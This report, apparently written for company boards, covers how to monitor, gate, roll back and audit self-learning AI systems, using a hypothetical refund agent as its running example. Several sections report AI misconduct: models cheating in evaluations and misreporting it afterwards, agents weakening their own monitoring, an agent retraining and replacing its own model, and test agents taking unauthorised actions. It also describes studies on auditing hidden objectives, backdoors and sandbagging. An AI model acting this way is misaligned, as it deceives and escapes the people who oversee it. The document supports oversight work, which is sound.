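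The method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. OpenAI regenerates only one reply, so the method wouldn't show the refund agent asking for a third document after a customer had sent two. A retailer that changes supplier would be replaying conversations that another company's model wrote. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues found that which model wrote a conversation affects how much it seems like a test, even after the new model has rewritten the last nine messages.

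### Agents that misreport their own work

Some measurements depend on the agent's own records of its work. If the refund agent writes "customer withdrew the claim" when a customer has stopped replying, every report based on those records will be wrong.

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published evidence that leading AI models give unreliable accounts of their own conduct. The models had to find a hidden string of characters in a simulated computer network without breaking stated rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested tried to cheat in some runs. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* puts the rate at 12.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. When AISI asked afterwards, the models didn't consistently admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time.

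AISI doesn't claim that the models meant to deceive anyone, and some may have misunderstood the rules. Hacking was also the assigned task in these tests, which made unusual behaviour more likely. But a false report misleads a company whatever caused it. The models' written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating, so checking that reasoning would not have reliably revealed it.

AISI can often detect cheating by combining an automated monitor with human review of the full record, but it warns that this may become less effective as models improve. For the refund agent, the equivalent is to compare its notes with the actual messages and payments, using records that the agent can't edit. The monitoring needs protection too, since OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had weakened their own monitoring.

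### What practitioners told NIST

NIST AI 800-4, the March 2026 report by Rao and colleagues, is the fullest survey of these difficulties. It draws on three workshops that NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held in April and May 2025 with about 200 outside experts and specialists from more than ten US federal agencies. The staff sorted participants' comments and extracts from 87 papers into six categories of monitoring. The examples in the table are for the refund agent.

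| Category | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Share of owed refunds paid |
| Operational | Does the service run consistently? | Payments that fail for technical reasons |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent and of high quality for the people using it? | Whether refused customers understand the reason |
| Security | Is it secure against attack and misuse? | Fraudulent claims that succeed |
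| Compliance | Does it follow laws and other rules? | Refusals that breach consumer law |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Whether some groups lose more refunds than others |

Rao and colleagues count baselines and thresholds as a gap, their term for an issue that has had too little attention. Participants asked whether anyone had established how a system performed at the start, and wanted a set amount of deviation to trigger a correction or review. Without a baseline, the retailer might know that 3% of today's refusals are wrong but not whether that is normal.

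Drift is hard to detect. Participants asked how to tell when a model has gone stale, and how to monitor drift when a company quickly acts on what it measures. For example, if the retailer corrects the refund agent after every alarm, the error rate may look stable even though each update pushes the agent in the same wrong direction. To notice this, the retailer would have to count its corrections as well as the agent's errors.

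Another barrier is that correct labels after release are "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable", according to one paper in the review. Some effects can be detected only through long-term tracking, which adds to the cost. Participants also complained that they had no trusted standards for monitoring and that it was unclear what to do when a monitor detected something unusual.

The report records what practitioners and researchers think but doesn't test any monitoring methods. It can't show which problem causes the most harm, or that a method nobody mentioned would fail. Its literature review stopped in June 2025, before most of the experiments described above.

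### Why monitoring is still worth doing

The GPT-4o update is evidence for monitoring AI systems after release, as well as against relying on tests. OpenAI missed the sycophancy in its checks before release but noticed it within three days of starting the release by watching real use. Monitoring didn't prevent the harm, but the harm ended much sooner than it would have if OpenAI had waited for its next planned update.

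A smaller release can reduce the harm further. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some employees access to a model that works on its own for long periods. Monitoring revealed unwanted behaviour that the existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of the model's actions. When it replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. OpenAI assessed the safeguards itself, but the case shows how monitoring can improve the tests for the next version.

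Even general monitoring can catch problems nobody was looking for. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that agents under test had taken unauthorised actions towards real people and organisations. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs. AISI had no dedicated real-time monitoring of the agents, and would probably have learned of the problem sooner if it had.

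These cases support using several kinds of measurement, provided they don't all fail for the same reason. Suppose a retailer has three checks, each of which catches a bad update 60% of the time. If they fail independently, all three miss it 6.4% of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). If they always fail together, they miss it 40% of the time, the same as a single check. For the refund agent, follow-up messages, customer ratings and complaints all depend on customers noticing a problem and reporting it, while an audit of randomly sampled claims doesn't.

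## How can a company limit what the system may change?

A company whose tests can miss a bad update needs to limit the harm any one update can do. It can start by deciding how often the system may change.

### Freezing, batches and continuous learning

A frozen system keeps the weights, prompts and memory that the company tested, so it is predictable but can't adapt when conditions change. *Regulating AI Adaptation* (Wu, 2024) measured this drawback in models that detect a collapsed lung, using AUC, the chance that a model rates a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. AUC fell by as much as 0.18 when the models moved to new sites, and retraining on a site's own data raised it by as much as 0.23. These two figures may come from different models or sites.

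A company that updates the system in reviewed batches collects new data, trains a candidate version, and has people examine the test results before release. With continuous learning, updates go live as soon as they pass automatic checks. If a system produced a new version every five hours, reviewers would have about 33 versions a week to examine, so software would have to make most of the release decisions.

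If the refund agent handles 10,000 claims a week and something raises wrongful refusals from 1% to 2%, another 100 customers a week lose money they are owed. If the retailer releases updates monthly, a fault that appears at a random time goes uncorrected for about two weeks on average, causing about 200 extra wrongful refusals. Continuous learning might correct it the same day. But if a continuous update caused the fault, the weekly audit of 400 decisions would take 2.5 weeks on average to raise an alarm, by which time there would be about 250 extra wrongful refusals.

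The choice between continuous learning and reviewed batches therefore depends on whether outside changes or bad updates do more damage. Continuous learning suits work in which people notice mistakes within hours and can undo them easily, as Cursor's programmers usually can. For refunds, it seems safer to review updates in batches, with a quicker procedure for urgent repairs.

The retailer can also treat each part of the system differently. It might freeze the weights, review new memory notes every week, and keep the returns period in a database that the agent consults. The retailer could then change that period from 30 days to 60 without the agent having to learn anything.

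### From a written list to a release gate

Before the first update, the retailer should write down what may change, who approves each kind of change, and what the agent may never change. The agent might be free to reword its messages, but it would need approval from the head of customer service to change when it asks for a second document. It would never be allowed to change the payout limit, the training signal or the activity logs.

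The list needs technical enforcement. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (2026) describes a controlled experiment in which an agent doing routine software maintenance retrained and replaced the model that powered both the application and the agent itself, without being told to. An agent without permission to alter weights or release software can't make such a change, even if it concludes that the change is the best way to fix a bug.

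The next control is the release gate. Cursor's gate tests each new version of Composer on tasks from its own engineers, but a gate also needs rules for deciding what to do with the results. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) presents such rules for medical AI and tries them on a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The rules use sensitivity, the share of sick patients the model identifies, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it correctly clears.

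AEGIS applies its checks in order of seriousness. It rejects a candidate version whose sensitivity is below 0.65. It sends a candidate to clinicians if sensitivity is below 0.66, if specificity is below 0.60, or if performance is more than 0.015 below a fixed reference, which for sensitivity was 0.723. A moderate change in the incoming data leads to conditional approval. A separate alarm warns when the version already in use is at risk.

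| Round | New data | Candidate's sensitivity | Decision on candidate | Alarm about current version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | More patients from the same hospital | 0.753 | Approve | No |
| 6 | Patients from another hospital | 0.809 | Conditional approval | No |
| 7 | Clean data, but a contaminated training set | 0.702 | Clinical review | No |
| 8 | 100 records with extreme values | 0.697 | Approve | Yes |
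| 10 | 25,000 corrupted records | 0.428 | Reject | Yes |

The separate alarm is useful because rejecting an update leaves the current version running, and that version may be failing too. In round 10, neither version was fit for use. A company in that position needs another way to do the work.

The researchers deliberately created the conditions in rounds 6 to 10, and they describe the thresholds as illustrative. The experiment therefore tests the decision rules more than their ability to catch real faults. Round 8 also seems inconsistent with those rules, because AEGIS approved a candidate that was further below the reference than the one it had sent for review in round 7. An independent reviewer should recalculate a sample of any gate's decisions.

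### Trials, rollback and a fallback

When a new version passes the gate, the company can first use it for a small, random share of cases. If the refund agent's new version handles 5% of claims, or 500 a week, a rise in wrongful refusals from 1% to 2% would harm five more customers a week. If it handled all claims, the same rise would harm 100 more.

A small trial also provides less evidence. Suppose reviewers check all 500 decisions in a one-week trial and stop it if they find 11 or more wrongful refusals. A version with the normal error rate would fail this test about 1% of the time, but a version with twice that rate would still pass about 58% of the time. Changes in frequent actions, such as document requests, are much easier to detect. The retailer also has to judge a trial by something other than the training signal, as OpenAI's trial of the sycophantic GPT-4o update shows.

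The retailer should store a reference version of the agent so that it can compare later versions with it and return to it if necessary. This should include the prompt, memory, tools and policy documents as well as the model's weights, because they all affect the agent's behaviour. A company that rents its model can store everything except the model, so it loses its reference version when the supplier retires that model.

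Rollback means putting an earlier version back into service. *Early and accelerated access programs for medical devices in the European Union* recommends staged releases and setting rules in advance for stopping or rolling back. Without such rules, the head of customer service might spend a week arguing that a bad figure is a coincidence. The retailer should also practise rollbacks, because a company that has never tried one may find that the old version no longer works with its current payments software.

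Sometimes no version is safe to run, so the retailer needs a fallback process that doesn't depend on the agent. It could give claims back to employees, but if each person can settle 300 a week, settling 10,000 in a week would take about 33 people, and the retailer may have bought the agent so that it could employ fewer. It could instead pay small claims automatically, send large ones to the remaining staff, and tell other customers to expect a delay. The board can compare the cost of this fallback in advance with the harm of leaving a faulty agent running.

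### What rollback can't undo

Restoring old software doesn't undo everything the newer version affected, and the first problem is memory. If the bad version saved a note that asking for another document settles difficult claims, the restored version will read that note and may follow it. This is a realistic concern because, in experiments by Menon and colleagues, sound models picked up drift from a weaker model's record. The retailer could also restore the old memory, but it would lose useful notes made since. Labelling every note with the version that wrote it lets reviewers remove only the suspect ones.

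Training data can also preserve the fault, because each customer whom the bad version wore down is recorded as a successful case. If the next update trains on those records, the system could learn the same behaviour again. The retailer therefore has to label cases by version too, and exclude or correct the affected ones.

People also adapt. Some customers will have learned that angry messages get refunds, and they may tell others. Others will have stopped submitting claims. Employees may have got used to approving whatever the agent suggests. The restored version then handles different claims than before, under less careful supervision.

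Rollback also leaves the system's past decisions in force. After 2.5 weeks at 100 extra wrongful refusals a week, about 250 customers are still without their money, and someone has to find and reopen their cases. These limits follow from how such systems work and have some support from experiments, but they don't come from a study of real rollbacks.

### The FDA's change control plan

The most developed official scheme for approving changes in advance comes from medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a new submission before a manufacturer makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A law passed in December 2022 allows an exception for changes covered by a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews together with the device. The FDA's nonbinding guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined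 Change Control Plan* (2024), describes the three parts a plan should contain, and the August 2025 version keeps them.

The first part, the description of modifications, lists each planned change and the performance expected from it. A manufacturer might plan to retrain its model on new data, accept images from another make of scanner, or adapt the device to a particular group of patients. The FDA recommends including only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. The description should also explain how often updates will happen, whether software or people will implement them, and whether every hospital will get the same version.

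The second part, the modification protocol, sets out how the manufacturer will make and test each change. It covers data handling, retraining, performance tests and the release of the update, including how the manufacturer will tell users about it. The manufacturer sets the pass marks in advance, so it can't lower them after seeing a disappointing result. The third part, the impact assessment, weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests will control those risks.

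A change that follows the plan needs no further submission. The manufacturer generally needs new approval if it makes a significant change that isn't in the plan, makes a planned change without following the protocol, or alters the plan itself. The device must also keep its intended use. If retraining fails to meet the agreed performance criteria, releasing the result anyway would deviate from the plan and generally make the device illegal to sell.

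The rules also provide some protection against gradual decline. The FDA clears many devices by comparing them with one already on the market. If that older device has a change control plan, the comparison must use the version from before any changes under the plan. A modified version can be used for comparison only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission. This is similar to replacing a reference version rarely and deliberately.

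The FDA will consider plans for fully automatic updates, but it recognises that they are more complex and suggests that manufacturers set limits on them. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* warns against reading a plan as general permission for a device to learn by itself or for its manufacturer to replace the model without restriction.

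### An authorised device, and whether such devices learn

Fibresolve, which the FDA authorised in 2024, helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Version 1 used only CT scans. The manufacturer, Imvaria, added a second model under its change control plan that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If that information is missing, the system falls back on version 1.

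In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026) ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. Sensitivity rose from 41.0% with version 1 to 44.6% with version 2, and specificity rose from 86.6% to 88.0%. The versions disagreed on only ten patients, and these rates imply that version 2 was right about eight of them. The improvement could be due to chance, but the plan required only evidence that version 2 wasn't much worse.

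"Much worse" meant a loss of 10 percentage points in either measure. If a manufacturer allowed such a loss at every update, performance could fall a long way. Imvaria's plan also requires each version to meet the original device's minimum standards of a sensitivity above 30% and a specificity above 80%. The research team includes Imvaria staff. The study used past scans, so it doesn't show how version 2 performs in daily use.

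Version 2 didn't learn from use either. Imvaria trained it on patients from the same development group as version 1. The update was a planned engineering improvement that people tested and released.

That seems to be typical. Wu found that manufacturers reported retraining on new data for fewer than 2% of FDA-approved AI devices, and new functions or marketing claims for nearly a quarter. The figures date from 2024, before the FDA's final guidance, and exclude any unreported retraining. But in October 2026, Afdideh and colleagues still described marketed devices as "generally locked" after authorisation. Medicine therefore has a well-developed procedure for controlling updates but very little experience of devices that learn continuously from patients.

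Few AI medical devices have a predetermined change control plan, though the reported share varies. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) found plans for 43 of 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans for 28 of 168 devices from 2024, or 16.7%.

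Inconsistent records may explain part of the difference. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* (2026) identified 34 radiology devices with plans, and for nine of them the FDA's database conflicted with the device's public summary. The FDA cleared 22 of the 34 in 2025, so use of the plans is growing. Most planned changes involved retraining, compatibility with other equipment, or improvements to the algorithm. None of the public summaries specified how much drift would trigger retraining, so a hospital that relies on them can't tell when the manufacturer should act.

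Before approving updates to its refund agent, a retailer's board could ask for the same three documents that the FDA does. The plan might allow monthly retraining on decisions that reviewers have checked, provided that the agent still pays at least an agreed share of the refunds customers are owed. Letting the agent settle warranty claims would fall outside the plan and need the board's approval.

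### Planned changes under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act uses a similar idea for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Providers of these systems must carry out a conformity assessment to check that the system meets the Act's requirements. A refund agent would probably not count as high-risk.

Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines a "substantial modification" as a change after release that the provider didn't plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems or alters the system's intended purpose. Article 43 requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, but for systems that continue to learn, it exempts changes that the provider specified during the first assessment and recorded in the technical documentation.

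For example, the provider of a recruitment tool might document that it will retrain the model every three months and release each new version only if error rates for men and women stay within stated limits. Retraining within those limits wouldn't require a new assessment. If the provider then adapted the tool to choose employees for dismissal, it would need a new assessment because the tool's purpose would have changed.

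*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't specify how much detail the provider must give about future changes. "The model may improve with experience" would cover almost anything and so defeat the purpose of the assessment. A list of exact changes could exclude most of the useful changes a learning system might make. Afdideh and colleagues add that no EU instrument yet provides an equivalent of the FDA's procedure, so although the exemption exists, a provider has no comparable way to get a detailed plan approved.

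According to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, the paperwork and expense of reassessment often lead manufacturers to sell devices whose models stay fixed. The proposed reform would add change control plans to EU medical device law, but only for changes that a manufacturer can predict when applying.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the AI Act, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. It delayed the requirements for high-risk systems, which had been due to apply from 2 August 2026. Leaseurope, a trade association, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms the 2027 date. Companies can use the delay to decide which changes they want to document in advance. The Act's separate duties to monitor systems after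 release also affect what directors have to oversee.

### Changes made by a supplier

A company's own list of permitted changes doesn't bind its supplier, and Facchini's study found no contract that guaranteed a stable model. *Rein in AI agents and retest when models change, IT leaders warn* (Murphy, 2026) shows that the problem concerns businesses as well as researchers.

The retailer can check for unannounced updates by sending the same 500 stored claims to the agent every day. A language model may answer the same request differently on different days, so the retailer must first measure how often this happens when nothing has changed. If the outcome normally differs from the stored one on ten claims (2%), the upper limit on a control chart is just over 19. A supplier's update that raised the rate to 8% would produce about 40 differences and almost certainly trigger an alarm that day. The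 retailer could then send incoming claims to its fallback process while reviewers read the stored claims whose outcomes changed.

A contract can reduce the need for such investigation. The retailer should ask for a named version that the supplier won't alter or replace during an agreed period. It should also ask for notice of any change, including changes to safety filters or hidden instructions, since these can alter the system's behaviour even if the weights stay the same. The supplier should keep the old version available alongside the new one long enough for the retailer to complete a trial. If the new version fails, the retailer should be able to refuse it and end the contract without penalty, taking its prompts, memory and logs. The supplier should also have to report known faults and keep records that help the retailer investigate past decisions.

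These terms are sensible to request but have no proven record, and a small retailer may have too little bargaining power to get them. It can still choose a supplier that offers dated versions, or run an open model itself and accept the extra work. Even if a supplier promises not to alter a version, it may later withdraw that version.

The length of the notice matters as much as the promise to give it. Some models in Facchini's study came with only three months' notice. If a card dispute takes 13 weeks to settle, a retailer that started a trial of the replacement the day it received such notice would lose the old model about when the first disputes were settled. It would have to judge the replacement mainly from its own audits and have the fallback process ready in case neither model was usable.

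## What can an audit establish?

The retailer's own reviewers check 400 of the refund agent's decisions every week. A board may also want an audit by people who neither built the agent nor run it. Such an audit can examine the company's controls, the agent's behaviour, or the objective it has learned, and each needs different evidence.

| Audit | Question | Evidence needed | What a clean result supports |
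|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | Do the safeguards exist, and do staff follow them? | Policies, approvals, test records, logs, interviews | The company did what it said it would do |
| Behaviour | Does the system act as intended? | Live decisions, stored cases, correct answers | Errors were below a stated rate for the version and cases tested |
| Objective | Has training given the system an aim that nobody chose? | Training data, reward code, earlier versions, freedom to question and inspect the model | These auditors, using these tools, found no such aim |

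A controls audit is the easiest to carry out because it consists mostly of reading records and talking to staff, but it can find no problems even when the system is doing harm. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update went through the company's usual checks, and an auditor who only confirmed that those checks took place would have had little to report. A behaviour audit could have caught the flattery if someone had tested for it. An objective audit is the hardest of the three, because a reward-seeking system can look exactly like one that does its job.

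### An audit of the refund agent

An audit can sensibly start with the training signal. The auditor compares the written objective with the code that calculates the reward, and checks whether anyone has changed that code since executives approved it. The auditor then takes a few hundred claims from the training data, works out the right result for each, and looks for claims that the signal counted as successes although the customer never got the money. If many of these contain an unanswered request for a document, the auditor has found the fault without examining the model's weights.

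Next, the auditor picks a week from several months ago and asks the retailer to rebuild the complete version that was running then. The rebuilt version should repeat most of the outcomes recorded that week. If the agent's outcomes vary on 2% of claims when nothing has changed, a rebuilt version that differs from the record on 15% is missing something, perhaps notes that the agent has since overwritten. If the supplier has retired the model, nobody can rebuild that version, and the auditor should report this as a gap.

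The auditor can then run the same claims through the rebuilt version, the reference version and the current one. Some of the claims should be new to the developers, so that nobody could have tuned the agent to pass. They should also look like ordinary claims, since models can often distinguish tests from real use.

Replay doesn't show how real customers respond, so the auditor also samples live claims as they arrive and follows them to the end. The size of the sample limits what the auditor can conclude. If the agent wrongly refuses a share p of claims, the chance of finding no wrongful refusals among n claims is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. For p = 1% and n = 300, that chance is about 5%. An auditor who finds none in 300 claims can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%, but would need to find none in about 3,000 to be equally confident that it is below 0.1%.

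These results are only as reliable as the logs. To check whether the logs are complete, the auditor compares them with records that the agent doesn't control, such as incoming messages and payments. Suppose 10,000 claims arrived in a week but the logs contain only 9,700, of which 97 (1%) were wrongly refused. If the 300 missing claims were all wrongly refused too, the true rate would be 397 in 10,000, or almost 4%, so the auditor can't vouch for the 1% until someone accounts for the missing claims.

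Finally, the auditor checks whether alarms led to action. For each alarm in the past year, the auditor finds out who received it, how long they took to respond and what they changed. A year without alarms is suspicious too. If the retailer keeps ten independent weekly charts, each with a 2% chance of a false alarm each week, it should expect about ten false alarms a year. The chance of having none is 0.98<sup>520</sup>, or about 1 in 36,000. It is far more likely that someone switched the charts off or widened their limits. The auditor can also plant a known fault in a test copy of the agent's records and see whether anyone reacts.

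### Searching for an objective that nobody chose

Researchers study audits of a model's objectives by planting an objective in a model and asking people who don't know what it is to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment of this kind by Samuel Marks and colleagues. The model had a reward-hacking objective and was further trained to conceal it. Three of four teams found the objective.

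The team that failed had no access to the training data. That probably mattered a great deal, because Marks's team had taught the model using documents that described the behaviour. The failed team couldn't search for those documents, so it had to get the answer from a model trained not to give it. One team's failure isn't enough to show that this was the reason. But a company that rents its model usually has no access to the training data either, and it should be wary of anyone who offers to certify the model's objectives from conversations alone.

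Human teams can't repeat such a contest once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues gave the auditor's job to an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 and built 56 models for it to investigate. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours and was trained not to admit it. Some flatter the user, for example, and others subtly favour Russia's interests when discussing policy. The agent makes ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeds if any is right.

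The agent succeeded in 35.5% of investigations with only an ordinary chat interface and in 58.0% with the best tool. That tool uses a second model to write many varied fragments of text, which the audited model then continues outside the usual chat format. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The success rate, averaged across tools, was 51.3% for the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents, and 22.2% for the hardest, which had learned from example conversations and been trained more strongly not to confess. In the hardest group, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

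Tools that examine a model's internal workings did worse than the best prompting tools. One of them, which pushes the model's internal activity towards honesty, lowered the success rate to 22.3%, partly because models then claimed faults they didn't have, which gave the agent false leads. The agent also misread good evidence. When summaries described a model becoming increasingly enthusiastic during conversations, the agent mistook this for sycophancy. So wide access helps only auditors who know how to use it.

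Later methods do better on some of these models. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports success rates of roughly 83% to 91% with an improved honesty tool, though only on models that had learned from documents. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that worked on all seven models its researchers used, after they had screened 13 and dropped six that didn't show their supposed behaviour clearly enough. Such weak behaviour is also a problem for the benchmark, because an auditor who finds nothing in a model that barely misbehaves has made only a minor mistake.

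Auditors can also look for a backdoor, a hidden rule that changes the model's behaviour when a particular trigger appears. In a pilot reported in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026), an AI auditor that judged one model at a time flagged 2 of 17 models with backdoors and none of 21 clean ones. It often found the altered output but wouldn't call it a backdoor without finding the trigger. The paper also cites two studies with stronger results. In one, GPT-6 Astra flagged 73% of 114 models with planted backdoors, and Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 56%. In the other, an agent that had the training data and could question the model from before and after an update flagged 56.2% of audits of harmful updates, at a threshold set to flag 1% of audits of harmless ones.

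The 56.2% figure gives a rough measure of how much the audit can reassure a board. Suppose one update in 100 is harmful. If the auditor flags an update, the chance that it is harmful rises from 1% to about 36%, which justifies an investigation. If the auditor finds nothing, the chance falls to about 0.44%, so a clean result from this audit would remove only a little more than half the risk.

Even that assumes the auditor does as well on real systems as in experiments. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether success with planted behaviours carries over to those that arise naturally. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their narrow training may have left traces that make their models easier to audit. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) reports a contest to detect models that deliberately do badly in tests. With ten models and one team of auditors, the contest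 was too small to estimate a detection rate. Its researchers concluded that people were still better at detection than automated agents.

If the refund agent learned to wear customers down, nobody would have planted that behaviour, so these success rates don't show how often an audit of its objectives would find it. Comparing the training signal with what happened to customers seems more likely to reveal it, and costs less.

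### How outsiders corrected Anthropic's account

A company may also describe its own results too favourably, and an outside reviewer with access to its records can sometimes show this. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed the section on AI that speeds up AI research in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published that August. The review doesn't address whether a product keeps to its objective, but it shows what outsiders can establish when the company controls the evidence.

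Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for how much AI accelerates AI research. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains that Anthropic meets this threshold when its models' capabilities improve, or it expects them to improve, twice as fast as before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause of the speedup. Cotra works at METR but wasn't involved in the project.

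*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that the public and private versions of Anthropic's report differed in tone. The public version stated that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

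The numerical difference is tiny, but the threshold was two, so whether readers thought Anthropic had reached it depended on the wording. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but also finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Someone who had seen only the public report could not have known this.

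METR reached its view during a larger project at Anthropic, which ran from 12 August to 29 October. METR's staff examined internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times as fast.

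The public can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists what METR saw but couldn't describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR kept the right to disclose whether its findings depended significantly on redacted information, so readers can tell which findings they have to take on trust.

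METR couldn't check everything either. Bot Mutiny reports that METR had planned to examine how Anthropic divided its computing power between improving capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that check partway through. Brinsa adds that METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models, so it worked from company records and staff accounts.

The project also shows several things that can affect an auditor's independence. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models for the work. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticised redactions.

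Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes worked under tighter terms for an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have stopped them publishing. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. But when a company can veto publication, the public can't know whether it has suppressed other reviews.

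A board can learn more from an audit than the public can, because it can require executives to show the auditor everything. The retailer's board could appoint the auditor itself, receive the findings directly, and ask for a list of anything the auditor requested but didn't get. It could also decide who approves the final wording of the published version. If the head of customer service chooses the auditor and edits the report, the board will learn mainly what that executive wants it to know.

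### What a certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to control its AI. A company can hire a certification body to check whether it meets the standard. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for those bodies. IEC (2025), which publishes it jointly with ISO, says it aims to support their competence, consistency and reliability. ISO says auditors need specialised knowledge of AI as well as clear rules. According to BSI (2025), the British standards body, specific competence criteria are being set partly because this certification market is new.

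Certification is a controls audit, as defined above. The retailer could earn a certificate by writing down the refund agent's objective, naming an executive responsible for it and testing every update, while the agent kept wearing customers down in a way the tests didn't cover. The board wouldn't learn from the certificate what share of owed refunds customers received. A supplier's certificate is even less direct evidence, because it covers how the supplier manages its AI, not how the retailer uses it. Directors who receive a certificate should ask which systems it covers, when the auditors visited, and whether they examined any decisions.

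The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's own body, brought new global standards into use in early 2025. It is also issuing minimum requirements for particular subjects, which IIA's *What are Topical Requirements?* describes as a baseline for assessing how an organisation governs and controls each subject. Each set of requirements takes effect 12 months after it is issued. IIA (2026) announced the third, on organisational behaviour, in a January bulletin. For AI, the institute offers a framework, and IIA Belgium's *IIA AI Knowledge Center* (2026) describes recent tools that support it.

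This guidance can help an internal auditor decide what to examine, but many audit departments won't have the technical skills to rebuild an old version of an agent or search for a hidden objective. They can hire specialists for that work. The specialists shouldn't come from the team that built the agent, or from a firm that hopes to sell the retailer a replacement.

### How quickly a finding expires

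METR published its review on 5 November, just over 16 weeks after the date of the models it covered. That is quick for such a detailed review, but a system that changes every five hours would have gone through more than 500 versions in that time.

Suppose each update has a 2% chance of changing the agent's behaviour enough to make an audit finding wrong. The chance that the finding still holds after m updates is 0.98<sup>m</sup>. With monthly updates, that is 78% after a year. With an update every five hours, it is about 50% after a week. The 2% is invented, but a company could estimate its own figure from how often past updates changed its audit results. Giving every audit the same expiry date makes little sense when some systems change hundreds of times as often as others.

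A finding about controls can remain valid through many updates, because it concerns the procedure rather than a particular version of the system. It stops being valid when the procedure changes, for example when software starts approving releases that people used to approve, or when the person who ran the checks leaves.

A finding about behaviour applies to the version the auditor tested, but the retailer can sometimes extend it to the current version by running the same claims through both. If the audited version wrongly refused at most 1% of claims and the current version decides 0.5% of them differently, the current version can wrongly refuse at most 1.5%. The retailer should always compare the current version with the audited one. It needs a new audit once this upper limit is too high to be useful or the mix of claims has changed.

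Comparing two versions of a model on a stored set of claims cannot show whether a finding about hidden objectives still holds, because a new objective might affect only claims unlike any in the set. Retraining the weights or replacing the supplier's model therefore invalidates the finding immediately. If the model learns continuously, an audit of its objectives will be out of date before the report is finished.

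## What do law and supervisors expect of directors?

In Delaware, where many of the largest US companies are incorporated, directors must make an honest effort to stay informed about the company's most important risks and respond to what they learn. Directors have no legal duty to guarantee that a self-learning system keeps to its intended objective, or that the company's audits will detect when it doesn't. US bank supervisors and the EU AI Act go into more detail about monitoring, but they address the company rather than its individual directors.

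### Delaware's duty of oversight

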